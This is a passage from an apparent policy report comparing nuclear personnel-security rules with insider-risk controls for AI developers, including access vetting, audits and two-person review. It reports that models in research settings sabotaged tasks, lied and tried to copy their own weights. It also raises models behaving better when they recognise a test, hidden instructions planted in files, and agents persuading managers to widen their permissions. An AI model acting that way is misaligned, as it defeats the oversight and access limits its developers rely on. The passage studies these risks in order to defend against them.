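| Drug testing | Limit to safety-sensitive jobs and specific suspicion | A single company |
| Observation | Combine logs with a duty to report specific acts | A single company |
| Shared records | Include only confirmed acts, and delete them after a fixed time | A consortium, if antitrust and privacy law allow |
| Appeal | Use a reviewer from outside the company | A single company or a consortium |
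| Audit | Publish basic results and test with dummy weights | A single company or a consortium |
| Inspection | Let outsiders read access decisions and logs | A consortium by agreement, or the government by law |

A company that acted alone would bear the cost and might lose recruits to less demanding rivals. A consortium could reduce this problem by making common procedures a condition of using its shared records, as the nuclear industry does. But the consortium would have less power over a member that preferred to leave, because a nuclear licensee that left its industry's agreement would still have to follow section 73.56.

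Voluntary rules are most likely to fail when a company is in a hurry. A nuclear reviewing official cannot let a new worker start before every required check is complete, even during an outage. Thiergart and colleagues would allow provisional access during vetting if the company added other controls. That may be reasonable for low-level access, but a company racing to finish a model could start using it routinely. A consortium should forbid provisional access to weights and have its auditors check every exception.

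### AI agents with access

Some AI agents, which are models that can carry out tasks with software tools, also have access to an AI developer's systems. They write code and run experiments, sometimes with permissions otherwise given to an engineer. Section 73.56 covers only individuals, and an agent has no criminal record or former employer to check.

Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, identify the same gap in government insider-threat programs, most of which refer to a "person" or "personnel." In research settings, models have sabotaged tasks, lied and tried to copy their own weights elsewhere. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that models that do this in artificial tests may not do it in ordinary use. They still call the risk "functionally indistinguishable" from that posed by human insiders, which goes too far because a company can examine,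 copy and shut down an agent in ways it cannot with an employee.

Martin and Mercer count a person as an insider if their conduct could cause harm and breaks the trust they were given, and extend this definition to AI by replacing "person" with "entity." They then look for AI counterparts to personnel security measures. Before a company grants a model access, the model's published documentation could serve as a rough résumé, and honesty tests could partly replace references. A public body could keep a record of past misconduct by particular models. Once the model has access, the company could monitor its actions and have models from other vendors check its work.

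Before giving a model any access, an AI developer can test it with a thousand realistic opportunities to steal, which no employer can do with a job applicant. This could produce direct evidence about rare behavior, which psychological tests for nuclear workers have never provided. The evidence would be weaker if the model could recognize a test and behave better during it.

The nuclear schedule would be much too slow for agents. A model's behavior can change when its developer retrains it or someone edits its instructions, so the company should repeat the tests after every significant change. An outsider can influence an agent without bribes or threats, by hiding instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. Martin and Mercer also warn that agents, like employees, may accumulate permissions over time, and that an agent might persuade a manager to grant it more.

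The two-person rule also needs adapting. If two independent reviewers each have a 1 percent chance of approving a harmful action, the chance that both approve it is 0.01 percent. Two copies of the same model may share the same flaw, so the chance could stay close to 1 percent. At least one reviewer should therefore be a human or a substantially different model, although even different models may have learned similar faults from similar training data.

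Pistillo and colleagues propose that organizations define in advance which behavior would make a model lose its access, monitor the model continuously, and have a procedure for containing it and reviewing the case. The reviewing official at a nuclear plant can similarly withdraw a worker's access during an investigation. A company should also make a named employee responsible for each agent and give the agent only the access its task requires. Thiergart and colleagues recognize misaligned models, whose goals differ from those their developers intended, as a distinct insider threat, but their first draft contains no measures specific to such models.
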